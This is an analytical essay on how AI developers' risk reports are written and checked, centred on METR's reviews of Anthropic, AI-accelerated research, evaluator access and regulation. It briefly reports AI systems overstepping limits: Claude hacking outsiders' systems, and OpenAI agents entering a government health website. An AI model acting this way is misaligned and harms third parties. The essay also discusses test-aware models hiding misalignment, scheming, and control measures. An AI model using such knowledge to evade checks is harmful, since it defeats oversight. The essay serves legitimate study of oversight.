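Anthropic's evidence included a survey of its own staff about how they used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic counted one missing answer as a "no" when it summarised the results.

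Counting a missing reply as a no may not change the result much by itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company asks 20 researchers whether a model could do their job, and 19 say no while one does not reply. Counting 20 noes gives a 95% upper bound of about 14% on the share of all its researchers who would say yes, and counting 19 gives about 15%. But if the missing person would have said yes, the bound rises to about 22%, and people who are unsure may be the most likely to leave a question blank. The small sample is the bigger problem, because even 20 real noes would be consistent with about one in seven of the company's researchers saying yes.

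A report's conclusion can depend heavily on which question was asked. If a survey asks only whether a model could replace a researcher, the answer may be "no" both for a model that saves an hour a week and for one that doubles the pace of research. METR objected that Anthropic's argument had a similar gap, because AI could greatly accelerate AI research, and so contribute to the danger, well before it fully automated the work.

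METR wrote that, based on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any important field. METR notes in its updated review that Anthropic also relied on internal tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, which the public could not see. Anthropic had shared some of this with METR, so secrecy only partly explains the gap between the report's evidence and its conclusion.

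Haste could explain the miscount but not the decision to rely on a small opinion survey. Someone trying to show that a model cannot automate research would naturally collect colleagues' opinions that it can't, which is the kind of search for supporting evidence that Leveson warned about. But Anthropic may also have had few better options, since nobody had a good measure of how much AI was speeding up research.

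### A higher rating in August

Anthropic's August 2026 report covers February to July. In it, the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to a security specialist's blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also retroactively raised its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, after finding a gap in its filters that nobody had noticed for eleven months. The blogger thought Anthropic wrote about automated research with noticeably less conviction than before, because its models had reached the top of its best tests. A test can no longer show that a model lacks an ability once the model gets nearly full marks on it.

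A company interested only in looking safe would not have raised its ratings or disclosed the gap. Zvi Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of these reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he credits Anthropic with volunteering alarming information.

In the misalignment argument, the most formal in the report, Anthropic reaches a strong claim from weaker ones. One of its main claims is that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does, and unknown to the company, is "very unlikely". In four supporting claims, Anthropic describes such misalignment only as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". These claims draw on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the way Anthropic trained the new models, and its alignment tests.

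Several pieces of weak evidence can support a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose a reader starts with a 50% probability of hidden misalignment, and each of the four lines of evidence cuts the odds to a third of what they were. If all four are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%. If two share a weakness and so count as one, the probability is about 3.6%. If all four share it, the probability is 25%, which few people would call very unlikely.

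A model that recognises tests could create such a shared weakness. It would undermine the alignment tests, as well as the experience with earlier models to the extent that this experience came from similar tests. Anthropic lists this possibility among four limitations of its argument, along with abilities that change suddenly as models grow. It also published Claude's review of the assessment, but that cannot reassure a reader who wonders whether Claude is hiding something.

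METR's response was fairly light. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

### Whether AI had doubled the pace of research

The August claim about automated research lasted less than three months. It depended partly on an early warning threshold in Anthropic's policy, which Cotra (2026) summarises in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic reaches the threshold when it sees, or expects to see, its models' abilities improving at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. AI's contribution must also be a plausible cause of the speed-up, rather than faster growth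 in computing power or other inputs. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans, by the time it reaches the threshold, to have made its models harder to steal and to be watching its own AI development closely.

In August, Anthropic said that Claude was writing a large majority of the code added to its products and that research was significantly faster as a result. But according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), it did not believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. In September it reported that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

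Anthropic's estimates of the acceleration also rose, to at least 1.5 times in its documents for one new model and about 1.7 times in those for another, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In early November, the company said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The main public evidence was an index that combines each model's scores on many tests. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all its evidence, METR thought progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster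 growth in computing power was not the cause, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

On the same day, METR published its assessment of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought Anthropic had understated the acceleration, and that the models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

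The October estimate alone cannot show where Anthropic stood in July. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher than the company's 1.7 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. At twice the old pace, the 16 weeks between mid-July and METR's review would bring as much progress as about seven months did before. A risk report can therefore be accurate when its authors finish collecting evidence but well out of date by the time a reviewer responds.

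The two sides may also have been measuring different things. In August, Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI, whereas METR compared recent progress with earlier progress. If METR's central figures are right, the rate of progress has risen from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI the rate would be 1.2, so AI makes research 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast. Anthropic would then have reached a doubling by October on METR's comparison but not on its own August one. The policy, as Cotra summarises it, is closer to METR's comparison.

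METR gave reasons why its estimate might be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. The estimate may be too low if automating more of the research speeds it up further.

In informal polls, Anthropic employees said that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence of greater acceleration, just as it had discounted the February survey that pointed the other way. One reason for caution is that researchers do more than write code. If coding takes up half of a researcher's week and AI makes only that half 12 times as fast, the researcher gets through the week's work about 1.8 times as fast.

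Real uncertainty explains much of this dispute. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argued that AI had plausibly more than doubled researchers' output by the summer, and some colleagues disagreed. If these people, who had no model to sell, could underestimate the acceleration or fail to agree on it, Anthropic's staff could have done so honestly too.

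Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but it was hard to say exactly how much. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his full reply, in which he also defends the redactions. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative because it was commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

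METR's conclusions also go further than the public evidence supports, because most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure is secret and readers have to trust METR's judgement. METR says so and describes what kind of evidence is missing. A company could do the same when it cannot publish its reasons for a rating.

On 10 November, Anthropic amended its securities filing to say it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. This let the company accept METR's practical point without saying its own August statement had been wrong. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the progress already observed was enough to cross the threshold.

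The July policy already counted expected progress as well as observed progress. Either Anthropic's expectations rose between August and November, or it did not give them enough weight in August. New results from unreleased models could easily have raised those expectations. But Anthropic also had a reason to prefer the later date, since it had promised to have security and monitoring in place by then. The public evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

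With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, "we do not believe we have reached twice the old pace" and "we have plausibly reached it" can both be fair. METR's wording is more useful as an early warning, because a company that waits until it is sure has less time to prepare. Anthropic could have given its August readers the same information by publishing its best estimate and a range with its statement about the threshold.

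### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Outsiders have published less about whether other companies' claims match their evidence, and too little to rank the companies. METR worked on risk assessments of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and gpt-oss-120b, according to its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025). OpenAI also answered a checklist of METR's assumptions about GPT-5, as Anthropic later did for its pilot. For Google DeepMind, the nearest equivalent is the outside review of its scheming safety case. METR's early 2026 study of four companies included OpenAI and Google DeepMind but did not check their claims.

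David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with major launches, overseeing 12 of them, and led the drafting of its current safety framework. He resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years at the company. Mowshowitz quotes at length from Robinson's essay explaining why he left.

Robinson wrote that AI companies were not nearly careful enough and that the underlying problem was their culture. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience keeping aircraft safe or preventing nuclear meltdowns. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. He also wanted new science to show, before anyone built more capable models, that they would behave safely when nobody was watching.

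These criticisms are better explained by haste and real uncertainty than by advocacy. Someone who asks for slower planning thinks people are working too fast to catch their mistakes. In an interview, Robinson said the trouble with alignment was not a lack of effort or resources but that "we don't know how" to do it. Even an honest safety report cannot supply that knowledge.

His account is also not an accusation that OpenAI's reports misstated the evidence. Mowshowitz, who identifies Robinson as the lead writer of the report on OpenAI's Astra model, thinks an attentive reader could see from it that things were badly wrong. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called Robinson's critique substantive and agreed that safety engineering from other fields had not taken enough root in AI. Achiam thought that practices good enough for the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents, but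 Mowshowitz, in a reply to Robinson, said the practices had already been inadequate.

Robinson is one former employee who had decided that the industry's direction was unacceptable, so he had reason to emphasise its faults. Achiam had less reason to agree with him, so his agreement makes the complaint about missing expertise more credible.

### Mistakes that favour the company

Advocacy is harder to detect than haste because a biased author and a careless one can make the same mistake, but the direction of the mistakes can help tell them apart. Six mistakes by Anthropic all made its models look safer or less advanced than they were. It overstated how far it could rule out that Opus 4 recognised tests, and at first called the pressure on its models' written reasoning negligible. It also counted a missing answer as a "no", overlooked a gap in its filters, missed an incident in its transcripts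 and, in METR's view, understated how much its research had accelerated.

If each mistake were equally likely to go either way, the chance that all six would favour the company would be one in 64. This figure overstates the case for bias, because two of the mistakes were overlooking a real incident and a real gap, and staff are unlikely to make the opposite mistake of discovering one that does not exist. Without those two, the chance is one in 16. Reviewers also look mainly for claims that are too reassuring, so the list may leave out errors that exaggerated the danger.

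Anthropic corrected or disclosed several of these mistakes itself, which is evidence against deliberate deception. Bias can still influence which answers people check. Anthropic investigated the pressure on Opus 4's written reasoning only after METR asked for details. If the first answer had been alarming, its staff would probably have checked it before sending it. Such selective checking is a milder form of advocacy than Greenblatt and Leveson describe, but it can leave errors in a report even when nobody meant to slant it.

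The clearest example of advocacy comes from outside the risk reports. Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies on behalf of AI safety, criticised Anthropic for a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders' systems. Anthropic wrote that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from the letter, and Amodei accepted, in a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, that the company could have handled the matter better. METR could question Anthropic's staff and ask for records before accepting a reassuring claim, but a member of Congress reading the letter had little way to check it.

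## Whether outside reviewers correct the bias

METR could ask for those records because Anthropic had agreed to give it access, on terms that changed from one review to the next. The terms matter because a reviewer can correct only the errors it can see, and warn readers only about what it is allowed to publish.

### The terms of METR's reviews

| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over the text | How Anthropic used it |
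|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Opus 4 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, an internal review, sample test data, staff's answers to questions | Could check the text before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement | Changed nothing |
| March 2026: sabotage by Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report, a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Could redact or veto | Had METR reword one minor point to reveal less about training |
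| May 2026: automated research | An unpublished supplement, including the staff survey's questions, and evidence from the March review | Could redact or veto | No redactions |
| 20 October 2026: misalignment | Only the internal version of the risk report | Could redact or veto | No redactions; METR made minor changes after feedback |
| 5 November 2026: automated research | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks, plus the private version of the risk report | Could redact any non-public information | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
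| Arrangement announced on 15 October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | Narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public; no veto | Too early to tell |

In 2025 METR and Anthropic had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check METR's text only for leaks. By March 2026 Anthropic could also veto a review. METR said this was because the process was still a pilot, and it wanted future terms to cover only redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues still worked under a veto in October because they had started before the new arrangement.

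Readers would not normally learn of a review that a company had vetoed. Anthropic let METR say publicly that the March and May reviews were under way, so readers could have noticed if either was never published. But a reviewer who wants a review published may soften it without being asked, and readers could not detect this from the published text.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from a document that Anthropic had written. They could find weak reasoning in it, but had little chance of finding a fact that Anthropic had left out. METR had tried to address this problem in the 2025 pilot by asking Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, then seeking private interviews with employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on its internal chat system, but METR interviewed only one person before publication. That employee's account broadly matched the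 company's, which is reassuring but weak evidence.

Under the arrangement of 15 October, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story. CNA reports that Anthropic may redact similar categories of information. That would be a milder restriction, because METR could take the information into account without publishing it.

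METR is so far the only evaluator with the highest of three levels of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit at the lowest level, is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

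Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. So an employee could tell Apollo about a serious problem, and the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

### What happens to the text

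METR's objections to the 2025 pilot fell from 23 to 12 after Anthropic revised the report. This drop doesn't measure how much more accurate the report became, because an author can remove an objection by correcting a false claim, adding missing evidence, or deleting the sentence the reviewer doubted.

Anthropic's correction about training pressure on Opus 4's written reasoning made the pilot report more accurate. METR also persuaded Anthropic to disclose that it had privately given METR an estimate of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. Readers still could not see the estimate, but they now knew that METR's agreement depended partly on it.

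Other revisions are harder to judge. In the first version of the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic wrote that one kind of corrupted training data "would struggle to compete with ordinary training". METR objected that Anthropic had not explained its reasoning and that the claim was not obviously true. After the revision, METR dropped this minor objection, along with five other minor ones and two significant ones. Anthropic may have added its reasoning or cut the sentence. METR's list includes only the old wording, so a reader has to compare the two versions to find out.

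Cutting an unsupported claim makes a report more rigorous only if the conclusion did not depend on that claim, or if the author also weakens the conclusion. Otherwise the report becomes harder to fault, but its conclusion is no better supported. The revision did not change the overall rating for Opus 4.6, "very low but not negligible".

Some of Anthropic's answers persuaded METR but were not added to Anthropic's report. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for rewards that might teach a model to seek power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, and that a basic check by people had found those tasks no more worrying than the rest. METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor and published the explanation in its review. People who read only Anthropic's report did not learn about the failed scans.

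In another private exchange, Anthropic told METR that a test of the model's ability to complete hidden tasks had methodological problems and probably overstated that ability. METR became slightly less worried about the ability but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained undetected errors.

Reviewers can also repeat a company's mistakes. In March, METR wrote that five of the 16 employees in Anthropic's survey had given worrying answers about Opus 4.6, and that all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. By May, METR had learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had already criticised the survey once, but it found this error only when it reviewed the survey more closely.

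In the version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that allowed for Anthropic's expected edits, METR no longer objected to how Anthropic presented its evidence. METR expected the company to make clear that one person had not answered the survey, which would make the sentence about it true. But METR still considered the evidence inadequate. The survey would still be small, and its most reassuring answer would be only that the chance was below 50%.

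In both March and May, METR published one review of the original text and one of the revised text. METR (2026) advised readers in March to use the review of the original, and repeated the advice in May. A review of the original text is a better guide to how a company writes when nobody corrects it, which matters because outsiders review only some of its claims.

Suppose a report contains 20 overstated claims. A reviewer notices 12, and the company fixes them. A review of the revised text would list no faults, although eight remain. A reader who also sees the first review knows that the original contained at least 12 overstated claims, and can reasonably suspect that there are more. The same problem arises when a red team repeats its old attacks on a repaired system.

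### Conclusions without the evidence

By November METR had much better access, but its readers could check less of its reasoning. Mowshowitz recounts that METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether its findings depended on what Anthropic had removed.

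METR's summary of the redactions, which appears in German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. METR included a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, but it could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they were meant to conceal.

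Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on Anthropic's behalf in the statement that ETV Bharat printed. He cited commercial sensitivity and the danger of helping other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check.

His safety argument is reasonable, since evidence about how AI speeds up research may also explain how to speed it up. But the company also has a commercial interest in the same redactions, and readers cannot tell how many it would have made for safety alone. Anthropic could help by giving a reason for each one, as it did in the Opus 4.6 report. That report had five redactions, four labelled as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR saw the hidden text and thought the labels mostly fair, though it found no intellectual property in one of the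 four and thought Anthropic could have published part of another passage with little downside.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the evidence itself should be public because the science is immature. Companies do not yet make standard safety claims that an auditor could verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. On this view, people cannot develop good standards if they rely on judgements whose basis they cannot see. Cotra works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, six weeks before the November report.

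Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) starts from the opposite constraint, since the company says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. The disagreement is mostly about how far readers can trust a reviewer's conclusions without seeing the evidence. Readers can rely on an accountant's signature without seeing the invoices because accountants share detailed rules and have a long record. METR has neither advantage yet, so its readers need to see more of the evidence.

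Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. Legislators or a government institute could then check METR's reasoning without making the evidence public and available to Anthropic's competitors.

### How independent METR is

METR relies on donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, according to KSL. It does accept model access and tokens from companies, which sell use of their models by the token, and it uses both for evaluations, research and engineering. Under Anthropic's criteria, an evaluator should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition better than the operational one, because it cannot study an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access.

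The experts cited in NDTV's story worry that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. This can bias the results even if every reviewer is honest, because some reviewers are stricter than others and a company can pick a lenient one instead of asking for changes to a review. Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers published because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic had become more open in the negotiations by the time it announced the new arrangement.

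Personal ties may matter too, though their effects are harder to trace than those of money. Karnofsky has acknowledged that few organisations are both expert and free of ties to Anthropic. A few METR employees commented informally on early drafts of the 2025 pilot before METR began its official review, and during the review METR and Anthropic staff discussed the material in a shared chat channel. Such contact helps reviewers clear up misunderstandings quickly, but it may also make them reluctant to tell people they know, and will need to work with again, that a report is bad.

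METR has criticized Anthropic. In May it found the evidence in one section inadequate, and in November it thought the company had understated how fast its research was accelerating. The day before Anthropic's October announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

METR has agreed with every overall risk rating it has reviewed. This could be because the ratings were right, or because METR felt free to criticise the arguments but not the conclusions. Outsiders cannot tell which, because nobody else with the same access has published a rating of the same risks.

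Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades. He said six people will struggle just to read a leading AI company's documents. Suzu Labs sells security services, but his point about capacity is sound. A larger difference is that bank examiners work for the government, so a bank cannot choose or remove them.

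### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested what happens when a company no longer chooses or pays its own auditor. They described the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked for two years with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants had to submit a yearly pollution audit. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor.

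The economists randomly selected 233 of 473 plants for a new system. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff then remeasured the pollution at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other 240 plants continued to hire their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, while the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit.

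Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. Plants under the new system responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (modest compared with the differences between plants), and the worst polluters cut the most.

| Feature | New system in Gujarat | METR's reviews of Anthropic |
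|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | Random assignment | The company, by agreement with METR |
| Who pays | A central fund, at a fixed rate | Donors, though companies supply access and tokens |
| Second check of the reviewer's work | Yes, on a random sample | None with the same access |
| Reward for accuracy | Extra pay in the second year | Reputation |
| Regulator who receives the result | Yes, with power to punish plants | None with power to block a model over the findings |

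METR already has something close to the payment reform. We cannot tell from the experiment how much that reform achieves by itself, because the economists introduced random assignment, central payment and second checks together. The second checks may have been essential, since an auditor who received a fixed fee and had no fear of being caught could still have reported a convenient number.

Pollution is also easier to check than AI risk. Technicians with working instruments should get similar readings from the same chimney, while experts may honestly disagree about whether a model has hidden goals. A second check would work best on the factual claims in a risk report, such as how many employees gave each answer or whether a search covered all the transcripts. Repeating Anthropic's July search, for example, might have found the January incident that the company missed. A second check would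 be less decisive for a rating such as "low".

The Gujarat auditors also had worse incentives than METR has. The plants they audited paid them, so a strict auditor risked losing business. The 52-point gap between their reports and the truth is therefore a warning about reviewers whom companies pay, not an estimate of METR's bias.

### What would settle the question

AI developers could run a similar experiment. Several developers would agree on a pool of qualified reviewers and a fund to pay them. An outside body would pick reviewers at random for a randomly chosen half of the sections in the developers' risk reports, and each company would choose the reviewers for its other sections. A second team with the same access would then recheck a random sample of the factual claims the reviewers had accepted, without knowing who had chosen each reviewer.

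Suppose the second team overturned five of every 100 accepted claims, whether the company or the outside body had chosen the reviewer. Letting companies choose reviewers would then seem to do little harm, and developers could concentrate on giving reviewers more access and freedom to publish. If the team instead overturned 20 where the company had chosen and five where the outside body had, chance would be an unlikely explanation, provided the claims came from many different sections. In that case, someone other than the developer should assign reviewers.

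To test overall ratings, two teams could assess the same risk with the same access, without conferring until both had finished. If they often disagreed, readers would know not to rely much on either team's rating alone. OpenAI now has four outside assessors but has given each a different focus, so their reports will provide little evidence of how often assessors disagree unless OpenAI asks two of them to assess the same risk.

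Anthropic could promise to release the evidence it redacted in November once that evidence no longer helps competitors. Other researchers could then work out for themselves how much of the acceleration came from AI, and check METR's conclusion that AI was probably responsible for most of it.

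## Whether the documents change decisions

A risk report can be accurate and well reviewed without making anyone safer. If executives would release the model whatever the report contained, the report can only make the release easier to defend. A document works as advice only if its readers are able, and sometimes willing, to act on bad news.

### Who receives the documents, and what the law requires

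No regulator in the European Union, California or New York requires AI developers to submit a safety case as such. The EU comes closest, because its AI Act places duties on companies whose advanced general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm, and companies can meet those duties by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code requires companies that follow it to give the EU's AI Office a "Model Report" when they put a model on the market, or up to about three weeks later if they supply an interim version first.

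The Model Report must include a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These resemble a safety case's argument and its defeaters. The company must also explain how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision. It may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must improve its safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it, and then assess the risks again. The AI Office can see the whole report except what national security law protects. A company therefore cannot withhold commercial secrets from it in the way Anthropic withheld them from readers of METR's November review.

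The code sets no figure for acceptable risk. Each company writes its own criteria and must justify them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce the rules from 2 August 2026 by requesting information, demanding access to models or recalling them. In principle, a company that writes a weak justification therefore risks losing a product.

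The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, emphasizes publication over argument. It covers developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it, and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally about every three months. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law does not let officials stop a release on the grounds that the risk assessment is alarming or unconvincing.

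New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, much of its wording comes from California's law, but it gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of 15 days. Companies will send their reports to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets one condition for large developers to operate a frontier model in the state, which is filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not whether the model is safe.

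Britain's AISI tests models by agreement with their developers. The experts who led drafting of the EU chapter admired its success in hiring technical staff, but noted in July 2025 that it had no regulation to enforce.

The US federal government relies on voluntary measures. In September 2026, executives from six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a non-binding accord at the White House. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that each company should have an outside auditor check its controls and a committee of independent directors oversee the auditors' reports. According to Tam's *United States*, several bills in Congress would go further, some with powers to suspend dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November.

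Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if the danger were foreseeable, imminent, and large enough to cost over $1 billion or to kill or badly injure more than 50 people. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model, so the burden of proof would lie with the government.

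A document that does not change a release decision may still influence a later law. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for future policy, because legislating too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people unprotected. The summaries therefore have a purpose even though the Office of Emergency Services cannot stop a release. Their accuracy also matters more, because a legislator may rely on them years after the company has replaced the model.

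### Why companies may go ahead without a safety case

In early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt argued that the strictest kind of safety case would probably not stop anyone when it mattered most. This "high-assurance" case is a thorough, auditable argument that a company has less than a 0.25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, over its lifetime. Greenblatt chose 0.25% to illustrate a level of risk at which going ahead might be roughly acceptable by ordinary moral standards, and had some sympathy for 1%. Greenblatt put the chance of companies making such a case at under 20% if AI that outperforms top human experts at almost all mental work arrived within four years.

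Security is one obstacle, because a thief could run a stolen model without its developer's safeguards. Greenblatt thinks no company is likely to be able to keep out the most capable states within four years, especially without crippling its productivity.

Ruling out a scheming model may be just as hard. Greenblatt saw only about a 15% chance that the evidence would turn out well enough to lower the probability of scheming to about 3%. Even then, control measures or some other safeguard would have to cut the remaining risk by a factor of 12 to reach 0.25%. Greenblatt saw perhaps a 40% chance that control measures could not achieve even a tenfold cut without burdening the company more than it could bear. On optimistic assumptions, earlier AI models might add the equivalent of six years of safety work, but about five of those years would come from models powerful enough to need a strong safety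 case themselves.

A company that could not make the case would have to pause for many years, and would fall far behind unless its competitors paused too. Greenblatt thinks that a company more careful than its rivals often should not pause, because it could use its models to reduce the danger from its rivals' models. Greenblatt also doubts that companies would stop even if they thought they were imposing a 5% risk of existential catastrophe every year. Some might stop if their leaders put the risk above 50%.

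Greenblatt worries about researchers who design tests for safety cases. If a good result would support a release but a bad one would change nobody's behaviour, the test can only be used to persuade people. Greenblatt makes an exception for tests that might produce evidence of danger clear enough to convince outsiders, and for tests that help engineers choose between safeguards. A control evaluation can therefore be worth running at a company that would never pause, as long as its engineers fix the flaws the red team finds.

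Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, thinks that safety researchers plan far too much for a world with enough political will to adopt costly and inconvenient safeguards, and that safety cases get more attention than their prospects deserve.

But most decisions require much less sacrifice than a pause of many years. An executive can delay a release by two weeks, limit it to certain customers or pay for better monitoring without losing the race. A safety case that fails to show that lifetime risk is as low as 0.25% may still show that one of these smaller steps is worthwhile.

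Political will can also grow faster than researchers can develop methods. Since Greenblatt wrote, the EU has published its code, and California and New York have passed their laws. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Australia announced plans for mandatory protections and a new regulator in November, the same day it released recommendations from a review of how OpenAI agents got into a government health website. If researchers had waited for political demand before working out what a sound safety argument contains, regulators would have had little to ask for. Greenblatt accepts that someone much more optimistic about regulation might value the work more.

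This reply does not fully answer Shlegeris, because the American laws require disclosure but not proof of safety. The reply is more convincing for modest safeguards than for a long pause, which no government has yet required.

### Decisions that followed an assessment

One way to tell whether a document caused a decision is to consider what the company would have done if the assessment had come out the other way. If Anthropic's staff could have shown in May 2025 that their new model did not need stricter safeguards, the policy would have allowed a release under the old ones. So the assessment and the written rule together probably led to the stricter safeguards, although the company might have chosen some of them anyway.

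In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. An assessment mattered here too, since Anthropic would not have had this reason for caution if the model had been no better at hacking than its predecessors. But the risk report on Mythos Preview rated the overall risk from misalignment as "very low", which is not an argument for restricting a release. The company's policy did not require the restriction either. Two months earlier, Anthropic had removed cyber operations from the dangers the policy covered, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted at the time.

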